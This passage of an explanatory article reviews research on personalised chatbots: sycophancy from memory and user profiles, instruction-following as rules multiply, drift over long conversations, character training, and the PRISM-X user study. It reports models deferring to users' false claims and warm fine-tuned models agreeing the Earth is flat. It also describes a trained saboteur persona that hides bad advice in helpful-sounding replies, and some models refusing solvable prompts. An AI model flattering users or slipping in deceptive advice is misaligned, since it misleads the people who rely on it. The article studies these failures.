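| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia questions answered correctly | 62% | 37% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, gave in to the user | 51% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, gave in when the user offered an argument | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia questions answered correctly | 40% | 22% | 20% |

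The reflective prompt worked well on Llama against bare assertions, but neither prompt did much once the user gave a reason. This is a serious weakness because people who are wrong usually have reasons. The trivia questions contained no opinion from the user, so the lost accuracy there is purely a side effect, which a user who watched only for disagreement would miss.

The prompts also worked better on some kinds of flattery than on others. Llama's feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems was positive 49% of the time without an instruction, and 25% or 35% with one. But when people described their personal lives, the prompts barely changed how often the models validated them or accepted their account of events, and that rate stayed above 90% in both models.

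Shapira and colleagues found that reducing newer models' deference to the user also reduced useful learning from the context. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on claims from users and on the same claims from an expert, a textbook or a tool. Half of the claims would have corrected a mistake. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the more a prompt reduced agreement with the user, the more it reduced acceptance of the reliable source, with a correlation of 0.87.

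The models' default behaviour followed the same pattern. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source gave the answer, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, and Sonnet 98%. A user who wants a model to resist bad claims would prefer Opus, while one who gives the model good documents might prefer Sonnet.

These results suggest that models agree with users partly because they treat a user's claim as information. In another test, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The models followed the user's false claim about as often as when the user would see the answer, so a tendency to please the reader can't fully explain the agreement, at least for factual questions.

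These results support the advice to ask neutral questions. Whenever the user suggested a wrong answer in these experiments, the model had answered the same question correctly without the suggestion, so leaving out the wrong opinion would have avoided the mistake without making the model distrust other sources. But users don't always know which of their assumptions are wrong, and a neutral question doesn't help if memory supplies the opinion anyway.

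### Filtering the memory or leaving it out

The simplest filter is another instruction. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. The instruction improved its results by 31.6% on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence, when the whole dialogue was in the context. But it lowered results by 13% to 21% on requests that needed personal information. Averaged over all five tasks, the instruction slightly improved results with the whole dialogue and slightly lowered them with the three memory systems tested.

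Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average results by between 10% and 28%, with the largest losses on requests that needed memory. The question doesn't specify what to check. As in the earlier experiments with expert disagreement, a model prompted to reconsider can change a right answer as well as a wrong one.

Hu and colleagues tried five methods that process memories after retrieval. Some had the model judge whether each memory was relevant, and others condensed the memories before the model used them. On GPT-4o-mini, the stronger methods improved the over-personalisation score by up to 20%, but they lowered performance by up to 8.5% on a separate test of how well the model remembered the user's conversations. The gentler methods kept that ability but improved the score by at most 6.7%. None came close to the score of the model without memory, though a product meant to personalise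 its answers shouldn't aim to match that score exactly.

Sun and colleagues got better results by intervening inside the model. They trained a small detector to estimate, from the internal signals, whether personal information was distorting a factual answer. They write the signal with the user's history as h(x, u) and the signal without it as h(x), so the history's contribution is

v = h(x, u) − h(x)

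When the detector's estimate passes a threshold, the method subtracts *v*, which restores the signal the model would have had without the history. Otherwise it makes a smaller adjustment. In one set-up with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 17% to 75% on factual questions and barely changed on personal ones, from 47% to 46%. A model this small would normally miss many more questions of this difficulty, so the test probably consisted largely of questions it could already answer. That would make both the accuracy lost to the history and the accuracy regained look larger than they would be in everyday use.

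When the researchers replaced the detector with random guesses, the combined score for factual and personal questions fell from 61% to 17%. Users of a commercial chatbot can't install such a detector, but a company could apply the same idea by deciding, for each question, whether to include the profile in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend that products restrict, rewrite or leave out profiles when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement.

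Users can do a rough version of this by keeping tastes and circumstances in their profile and removing opinions on matters of fact. The gardener would keep the clay soil and the preference for metric units, and delete the opinion about sand. For a question like "Was I wrong?", a conversation without memory is safer. But leaving the profile out only removes the sycophancy that the profile added. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT 4.1 Mini failed to mention the user's fault in 73% of its replies even when it had no information about the user.

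## Do instructions hold as they multiply and conversations lengthen?

Suppose the gardener adds a rule to their custom instructions after every annoying reply, and has ten rules by the end of the year. ChatGPT then drafts ten newsletters and follows the rules 90% of the time. It may have broken one rule in every draft, so the gardener has to correct all ten drafts, or broken all ten rules in one draft and none in the other nine.

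Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, call the share of instructions followed "instruction-level accuracy", and the share of replies that follow every instruction "prompt-level accuracy". If a model follows each of *k* rules with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of fully compliant replies is

pᵏ

With *p* at 95%, that gives 77% for five rules, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty.

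The measured rate of compliance also depends on how replies are checked. When Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once, a program found that 21.3% of the replies followed all ten. When GPT-4o judged the same task, the figure was 65.7%. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, but the choice of judge still matters in newer tests.

### How many rules can a model follow?

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, avoided the problem by using only rules that a program can check. There were 36 kinds, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a banned letter or a list of required words. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, wrote short texts under one to twelve of these rules. On average, the share of rules followed was close to

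72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule made the models about 8% less likely to follow any given rule, and also gave them another rule they could break.

With eight rules, the models followed 40.7% of the rules on average, and 5.7% of replies followed all eight. If each rule had an independent 40.7% chance of being followed, only about 0.08% of replies would follow all eight. The actual share is more than 70 times as high, so the successes cluster in certain replies.

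Much of this clustering comes from the difference between good and bad models. If one model follows each rule 80% of the time and another never follows any, their average is 40%, and the formula predicts full compliance with eight rules in 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, of replies. But the better model would fully comply in 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its replies, so the average for the two would be 8.4%. Applying the formula to each of Vasileva's models separately, and then averaging, gives about 1.5%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from prompts that had easier rules. Rules can also depend on the same feature of a text, so that a wrong number of sentences breaks several at once. Vasileva found that these links were weak overall, with an average correlation of 0.067 between the failures of two rules.

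GPT-5.5 did best, but even it followed every rule in fewer than half of its replies once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. These figures probably understate how well models follow rules in everyday use, because the rules were odder than most people's preferences and some failures had other causes. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when it could write up to 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the solvable prompts they failed.

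The kind of rule also mattered a lot. Even with eight or more rules in force, the models avoided a forbidden word 87% of the time. Rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, lost their effect about twice as fast as rules about words. A model can avoid a word one choice at a time, but it has to track a sentence count through the whole reply. If the gardener's custom instructions contain many rules, the ban on em dashes is therefore likely to outlast the 300-word limit.

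Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, went much further, giving five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five of the rules concerned the essay's length, paragraphs, punctuation, first word and last sentence. All the others required or banned particular words. These are the shares of fully compliant replies:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
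| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its replies when given 10 rules, 23.8% when given 40, and none when given 80. If every further ten rules had been as easy as the first ten, it would have fully complied in 77% of replies at 40 rules (0.938⁴) and 60% at 80. Part of the shortfall may come from the task, since working dozens of required words into a short essay is hard for anyone. Eliav tried laying out the rules in markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and no format was reliably best. Gemini Flash, however, did much worse with prose and tables from 40 rules upwards, and some of its replies contained no essay, just a fragment of text that seemed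 to be checking the rules.

Models can follow many more rules when the rules are simple enough. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, copy out meaningless text while replacing certain words with others. It could apply 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% accuracy. Kutomanov also cites results from IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which 20 models had to fit up to 500 given words into a business report. With 500 words, the best model included 68%. Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while GPT-4o's accuracy began to fall much earlier. When given 150 to 200 words, the models missed more from the end of the list than from the beginning.

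So the number of instructions a model can follow depends on what kind they are. It can follow a fairly long list of banned words, but even a handful of rules about counting and structure may be too many.

Vasileva tested several ways to raise the limit, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its reply helped DeepSeek V4 Pro a good deal, GPT-5.5 a little and Claude 4.7 Opus not at all. With five attempts at the same prompt, models could follow one or two more rules, provided that software could pick out a compliant reply. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds one time in five would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. The actual improvement was about two-fifths of what this kind of calculation predicts. The attempts often repeated the same mistakes in different words. Deleting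 a rule that no longer matters may help more than any of these methods.

### What happens over 50 turns?

The gardener may also spend an afternoon on one newsletter, asking for dozens of changes in the same conversation. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 such conversations, each with 50 requests from a made-up user. The rules the models had to follow came from real conversations with chatbots, and included answering without pronouns. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

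A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule then in force. Accuracy fell as follows between the first turn and the fiftieth:

| When the user gave the rules | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

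The 63% overstates the effect of length, because models had one rule to follow at the first turn and three at the last. But once all three rules were in force, models that had received them one by one still did worse than models that had received all three at the start.

A judge model scored the replies, and it tended to be too strict, unlike the one Harada and colleagues tested. In a separate check, it rejected 11.5% of the replies that followed their rule and accepted only 0.7% of those that broke it. A model that always followed its rules would therefore score about 88% with one rule and, if the judge's errors were independent, 69% with three. The judge's strictness lowers scores at every turn, so it shouldn't by itself create a decline.

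The study included none of the strongest models of 2026, and Gemini's smaller losses suggest that better models drift less. But Gemini ended below 60% in the conversations where three rules accumulated.

### Why does an instruction fade?

A model may stop following an instruction that it can still find in its context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models had to play a character. They answered direct questions about the character consistently, but their behaviour in ordinary conversation drifted away from it. Similarly, the models in Eliav's study recalled facts from documents of up to 64,000 tokens with at least 98% accuracy.

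One likely cause is the diluted attention described earlier. If a model attended equally to every token, an instruction of *P* tokens would receive *P/n* of the attention in a context of *n* tokens. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how quickly a prompt's influence declines in real models. Xiang placed the same human-written text after two different prompts and compared the model's internal signals as it processed that text, so any difference had to come from the prompts.

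In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t⁻⁰·⁶, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt, so after ten times as many tokens, about a quarter of the difference remained (10⁻⁰·⁶ ≈ 0.25). The difference shrank about as fast whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed by one word.

To test whether dilution causes this decline, Xiang cancelled it by multiplying the attention weight of each prompt token by n/P. With equal attention otherwise, the prompt's share becomes

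n / (n + n − P)

For a prompt of 100 tokens, the shares are:

| Tokens in the context | Prompt's share, normally | Prompt's share, with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

In Pythia-160M, a very small research model, the boost greatly slowed the decline. After the text grew tenfold, 22% of the difference between prompts remained in the last layer without the boost, and 56% remained with it. Boosting a different stretch of text of the same length left only 30%, so the extra attention has to go to the prompt itself to have much effect. Adjusting the boost separately for each attention head stopped the decline but made the model far worse at predicting text. Xiang measured internal signals in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how much of the drift in a large chatbot comes from dilution.

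A model may also drift because it imitates its own earlier replies. An em dash in the third draft of the newsletter makes another more likely in the fourth. But imitation can also preserve an instruction. Xiang let two small models write freely, then had software guess which of two prompts had come before, using a few of the words around the 512th token. By then the software could not detect the prompt's details or genre, but it could still identify the prompt's language in 81% to 84% of cases. A model that starts in French has its own French text to imitate, so it usually continues in French even after the prompt has lost most of its direct influence.

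The best evidence on imitation concerns sycophancy. Eliav summarises a 2026 study by Prasad, with 80,433 trials on six models, in which the length of the earlier conversation reliably mattered only in the smaller models. Whether that conversation had been full of agreement or of correction mattered much more. The results of Canaverde and colleagues only partly fit an explanation based on imitation. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its starting level, although all the earlier replies had followed a different rule. But it then fell faster than it had after the first turn, as imitation would predict.

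Text can also drop out of the context, as when ChatGPT shortens a long conversation and loses a rule from an early message. Canaverde and colleagues removed old text when a conversation became too long for a model. But in the conversations with random changes, every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns and accuracy still fell by 27% on average, so instructions can evidently lose their effect well before they leave the context.

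### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2-7B, all from 2024, on a rewriting task and on simulated customer conversations. At each turn they measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for sticking to the original goal. With *D* for this distance, they fitted the equation

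change in D = a + bD

When *b* is negative, the distance tends towards a resting level of −a/b. For example, if *a* is 10 and *b* is −0.5, a distance of 10 grows by 5 at the next turn, a distance of 30 shrinks by 5, and a distance of 20 stays the same. The fitted values of *b* were negative. Reminders of the goal lowered the estimated resting level, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unusually high measurement is often followed by a lower one by chance, so random noise can also make *b* negative. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns. In the newer experiment by Leins and colleagues, models were still drifting after 28 turns, though on a different measure.

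Drift must level off eventually, because a model that has returned completely to its default behaviour can't drift any further. The number of rules the model still follows by then matters more to the gardener, since drift could level off with the model following nine rules out of ten or only two.

### What if instructions conflict?

Some apparent drift is obedience to a newer instruction. In their rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues first told the model to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, then gave it requests such as "make it more conversational". Under OpenAI's order of precedence, the model should keep the formal tone if that instruction came from a system message, but drop it if it came from the user. A test that measures every reply against the first instruction would count a correct change of tone as drift.

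Models don't always follow rules placed in the system prompt more closely than rules placed in a user's message, even if the system prompt has higher authority when instructions disagree. Eliav tested both positions with no conflict between system and user instructions. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

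Applications often combine a long system prompt with a request from the user. AgentIF, a benchmark that Kutomanov describes, uses instructions of this kind from real agents. The best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that were impossible to satisfy, to see which rule the models would break. One kind required a word such as "telephone" but banned the letter "e". The models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers, the models followed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. All 15 models showed this preference.

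These rules had equal authority, so no order of precedence could decide between them. If the gardener's custom instructions ask for both "full planting details" and "under 300 words", the model will have to sacrifice one, possibly the one the gardener cares about more. It's safer to say which rule matters more, or to delete one. When a preference changes, telling the model that the new rule replaces the old one should also help, since accuracy recovered well after replacements in the 50-turn conversations.

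### What should a reminder contain?

Repeating instructions brings them closer to the reply. Kutomanov recounts a 2024 study of 20-turn conversations about images, in which the user set as many as six requirements. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share of requirements that models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so the models could evidently follow many of those they had been missing. The study tested older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

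Leins and colleagues compared kinds of reminder on four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models). Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, giving a score of up to 54. The symptoms should have stayed about equally visible throughout, but without a reminder the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

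| What the model received | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full description of the character again | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instructions about the behaviour that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The general reminder and the full description came at fixed times. Sending them only when the score had moved too far worked no better overall, with reductions of 27% and 38%. Their effect was also brief, because each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. The score typically dropped by about five points in stretches without a reminder, although these stretches include the steep fall at the start.

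The specific instructions worked far better than anything else, but the model that wrote them had an advantage, because it was given the judges' rating of each symptom and what that rating should have been. Leins and colleagues also sent these instructions only when the score had drifted, so they didn't test the wording separately from the measurements behind it.

Still, the result suggests that if em dashes reappear in the newsletter, "You used em dashes in the last two drafts, so use full stops or commas instead" is probably more effective than "Remember my instructions". This depends on the gardener noticing the problem.

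A developer who can change a model's internals can also increase its attention to the instruction directly. In Xiang's experiments with small models, a mild boost made them follow instructions more closely but also echo the instruction's wording in their replies. In conversations with several turns, a boost that grew with the length of the text worked no better than a constant one of the same average strength.

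### Can a style edit in the weights replace the reminder?

If text keeps losing its influence, it might be better to put the style into the weights. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, did this without any further training. As in activation steering, they derived a direction *r* for a style, such as poetic or concise, from a model's internal signals, here by running 10,000 requests with and without a system prompt that set the style. They scaled *r* to length one and then changed the matrices that write to those signals:

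W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

The term r rᵀ W is the part of the matrix's output that lies along *r*, so the edit enlarges that part and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a matrix would output (3, 1), the style direction is (0, 1) and *α* is 1.2. The edited matrix outputs (3, 2.2). Activation steering would instead add the same vector whatever the output was.

On Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, a system prompt was slightly better than editing the weights at producing a single style. GPT-4 judged that 99% of replies had the requested style with the system prompt, 95% with the edited weights and 82% with preference fine-tuning. These results don't support Xu and Sheng's claim that their edit produces the style much more reliably than a system prompt. The edit was better at combining two styles, such as pessimistic and poetic, scoring 92% to 95% compared with 75% for a system prompt. Adding two directions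 together may be easier for a model than reconciling two descriptions.

The edit produced lower-quality replies than the system prompt, averaging 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.62. It also lowered the scores of two models by more than three points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The strength *α* needed careful tuning. The best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.0 only 45% of the replies had the right style.

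An edit of this kind should last better than a system prompt, because it can't drop out of the context and it acts on every token, however long the conversation. These scores don't test this, since they come from single replies, where the system prompt's influence has had little time to fade. In a long conversation, any lapses in the edited model's earlier replies would still be in its context and could pull it away from the style.

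The edit is also limited to fairly general styles the model can already produce. When Xu and Sheng tried to make a model act as a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the edited model gave inconsistent answers and lacked the expertise that an ordinary prompt brought out. The gardener could perhaps use such an edit to make every newsletter more concise, but would still have to explain in words what belongs in it.

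## Does training change behaviour better than prompting?

A garden centre that wants its chatbot to have a dry sense of humour can describe the humour in the system prompt or train the model until it is dry by default. In earlier results, fine-tuned models imitated authors better than prompted ones did, but models often used a fact more flexibly when it was in the context than when they had learned it in training. For tone and character, too, training does better on some tests and prompting on others, partly because the tests measure different things.

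### Training a character into a model

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt 11 personas. Most were harmless, such as a sarcastic or a poetic assistant, but one was a saboteur that hid bad advice in helpful-sounding replies. For each persona the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, then trained the model in two stages:

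1. **Distillation.** A larger model answered a set of requests with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same requests without it. Preference fine-tuning then made the small model's replies more like the larger model's and less like its own.
2. **Introspection.** The small model, now partly in character, wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and produced 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on all 12,000 texts, so that it would learn details of the character that the constitution left out.

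The first stage uses direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference fine-tuning. It takes a chosen reply *y⁺* and a rejected reply *y⁻* to the same request *x*. With θ for the original weights and θ′ for the new ones, training mainly tries to make this number smaller:

−log σ( β [ log (p_θ′(y⁺ | x) / p_θ(y⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ′(y⁻ | x) / p_θ(y⁻ | x)) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, here 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the result is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in square brackets becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and the result falls to about 0.626.

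The formula uses only the differences between the two replies, and it doesn't separate the differences the researchers care about from the others. If the sarcastic replies are also longer than the plain ones, the model will probably learn to write longer replies too.

### Does the character survive?

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the personas persisted when the models were told to abandon them. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 requests, for example to ignore any role-play and reply in a way that felt true to the model's real identity. A classifier then guessed which of the 11 personas had produced each reply. Accurate guesses meant that the persona had persisted despite the instruction.

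Models prompted to adopt a persona often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and the second training stage improved on the first.

The instructions asked for the model's natural manner, which is arguably sarcasm for a model trained to be sarcastic, so the test shows that training changed the default behaviour, while the system prompt only masked it. It isn't obvious that a model should keep its persona when asked to drop it, since a customer who tells the garden centre's chatbot to stop joking would be annoyed if it carried on. All three models were small, and a larger one might keep to its system prompt better.

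A second test examined whether a trained model would drift back towards the plain style after a plain first reply. The original, untrained model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The researchers scored the classifier with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. After the first training stage alone, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both stages, they were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. So a trained character can mostly withstand one out-of-character reply, though this is little evidence that it would withstand fifty.

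The trained models also seemed to write better. GLM 4.5 Air, used as a judge, rated their replies more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. However, the same model had written the chosen replies for the first stage, so its ratings may just reflect a bias towards text that resembles its own.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that, apart from the saboteur, character training hardly affected general ability, but their results for Qwen are a little less reassuring. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with a loving one. Its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose from 59.5% to about 70%. Llama's and Gemma's scores changed much less with these two personas, so the loss was not consistent across models, but someone who trained only Qwen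 would have reason to check its factual accuracy.

### PRISM-X: 530 people compare four models

A classifier can't say whether people like the result. The largest test with real users comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, 1,500 people had described what they wanted from AI and rated replies from 21 models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

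- a generic Llama 3.1 8B
- a Llama model with a system prompt about the participant
- a copy of the 8B model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together
- a copy fine-tuned on the same ratings, but with ten extra trained vectors for each person

Each participant was randomly given one of four versions of the prompted model. The versions had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and their prompts contained either demographic details, such as age and employment, or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's earlier ratings and conversations.

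Each participant held four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent the same opening message to all four models, picked the best reply, talked to each model, and then ranked and rated the models.

| | Generic | Prompted | Trained on pooled ratings | Trained for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
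| Share of first choices | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of being the first choice, relative to generic | 1 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rating out of 100, compared with generic | 0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic | 0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

Both fine-tuned models did better than the generic model on every measure, and the prompted model did worse than the generic one. The ranking was the same for emotional wellbeing, which the training data did not cover.

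Training for the individual raised the rating by only 1.5 points over training on pooled ratings, and the difference in final rankings could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from learning what people in general liked. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people from very different backgrounds share many preferences. They also point out that returning participants may have raised the same topics as in 2023, in which case the pooled model had already learned something about them.

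The individual vectors took up the space of ten tokens, while the demographic prompt averaged 175 tokens and the longer one 581. On average, the prompts were therefore 38 times as long as the vectors. This comparison covers only running the models, not collecting ratings and training on them.

### Why did the prompted model lose?

Much of the answer is length. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. Prompted replies averaged 262 characters and generic ones 306. A difference of 44 characters predicts odds of

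1.57⁻⁰·⁴⁴ ≈ 0.82

which is almost the 0.80 that the researchers observed. Replies from the fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, and the extra 49 predict odds of about 1.25. That covers most of the pooled model's advantage (1.31) but less of the individual model's (1.46). Kirk and colleagues got a similar result when they adjusted for length statistically. The individual model kept a clear lead, the pooled model's lead shrank a lot, and the prompted model was no longer significantly less popular in people's choices and rankings.

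The prompt's content also seems to have mattered. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the prompted versions minimal, but the average rating was 52 with only demographic details, such as age and job, and 59 with the longer profile based on people's real preferences. The generic model's rating also works out at about 59, so the longer profile appears to have made no difference on average, while the demographic details alone appear to have made the replies worse.

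This is weak evidence against the custom instructions and memory in current products. The models were small, and the researchers hadn't tried to optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. A company could also combine training with prompting, but the experiment didn't test a fine-tuned model that received the longer profile.

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. These simulated users put the four models in the right order overall, but they picked the same favourite as the real person only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. (People's ratings agreed with their own rankings 69% of the time.) The simulated users were also far more flattering towards the models, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, against 1.2 for the humans. This is a reason for some caution about personalisation studies that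 rely on simulated users, at least where they make claims about individuals.

### Where prompting wins

Prompting does very well when the task is to bring up a particular subject or idea. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this with 500 concepts for each set-up, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A model had to answer an ordinary request while working the concept in. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for answering the request, and for fluency, and the researchers combined the three with the harmonic mean:

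3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model can't do well by writing incoherent text about bridges.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering method | 0.57 | 0.52 |
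| Steering with an average difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Prompting and the best fine-tuning did equally well on the smaller model. Prompting did better only on the larger model, presumably because that model was better at following instructions. Even the larger model had only nine billion parameters, so the gap may well be wider with today's models.

The design also favoured prompting. Fine-tuning had only 72 example replies for each concept, while Maiya and colleagues used 12,000 texts in their second stage alone. The replies were at most 128 tokens long, too short for an instruction's effect to fade. *AxBench* measures how well a method can evoke a concept once, and a sentence of plain English is hard to beat at that task.

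These results may understate how well steering works. Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's internal signals into many features, which scored only 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the features more carefully and scored close to LoRA fine-tuning. In Wu and colleagues' results, though, LoRA itself scored below prompting, averaging 0.62 against 0.89.

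Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with steering on 50 behaviours, using Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored slightly higher than a simple prompt for personality traits such as extraversion (90.8 to 87.9 out of 100) and misaligned behaviour such as deception (71.3 to 69.4). The prompt scored much higher for character types such as a pirate (88.7 to 67.1) and public figures such as Marie Curie (89.1 to 51.4).

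Changing a model's activations along a single direction can apparently make it more outgoing, but can't supply the facts about who Marie Curie was. The edit that failed to turn a model into an orchid specialist had the same limitation. A prompt can name the person, and the model can then recall the rest.

Steering made replies much worse in these tests too. Their score for relevance, or staying on topic, was 44, compared with about 80 for prompting. But the tests used steering strengths from 1 to 20, and relevance fell towards zero at the top of that range. If the average includes those runs, a carefully chosen strength would score higher. Steering did much better when Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at equal coherence.

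### Training for warmth costs accuracy

Training a persona into a model's weights can change more than how the model speaks. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without altering the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B up to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

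The warm models gave more wrong answers on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. In the researchers' example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees that it is.

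The training data did not teach the models that the Earth is flat. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns to be warm becomes less honest. To check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, they trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Error rates in these models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of their loss of accuracy.

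A company might easily miss the problem, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, apart from the smallest one, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

The researchers also put the same instructions for warmth into the system prompts of three models. Accuracy fell by a smaller amount than after training, and less consistently. But when users stated false beliefs, the prompt still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 for Llama 70B. The smaller average drop could mean that prompting does less harm than training for the same amount of warmth, or just that the prompted replies weren't as warm.

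### Training on what people like

In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's ratings, without aiming to make them warmer. When a judge model compared the results, the fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend rather than a tool. They were also 0.46 points more specific and slightly less willing to take a position.

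Participants gave higher ratings for nearly all of these changes. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, each point of sycophancy with 2.3, and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these figures by the size of each change gives a rough estimate of how much each trait added to the ratings, about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. So flattery helped make the fine-tuned models popular, but it wasn't the main reason.

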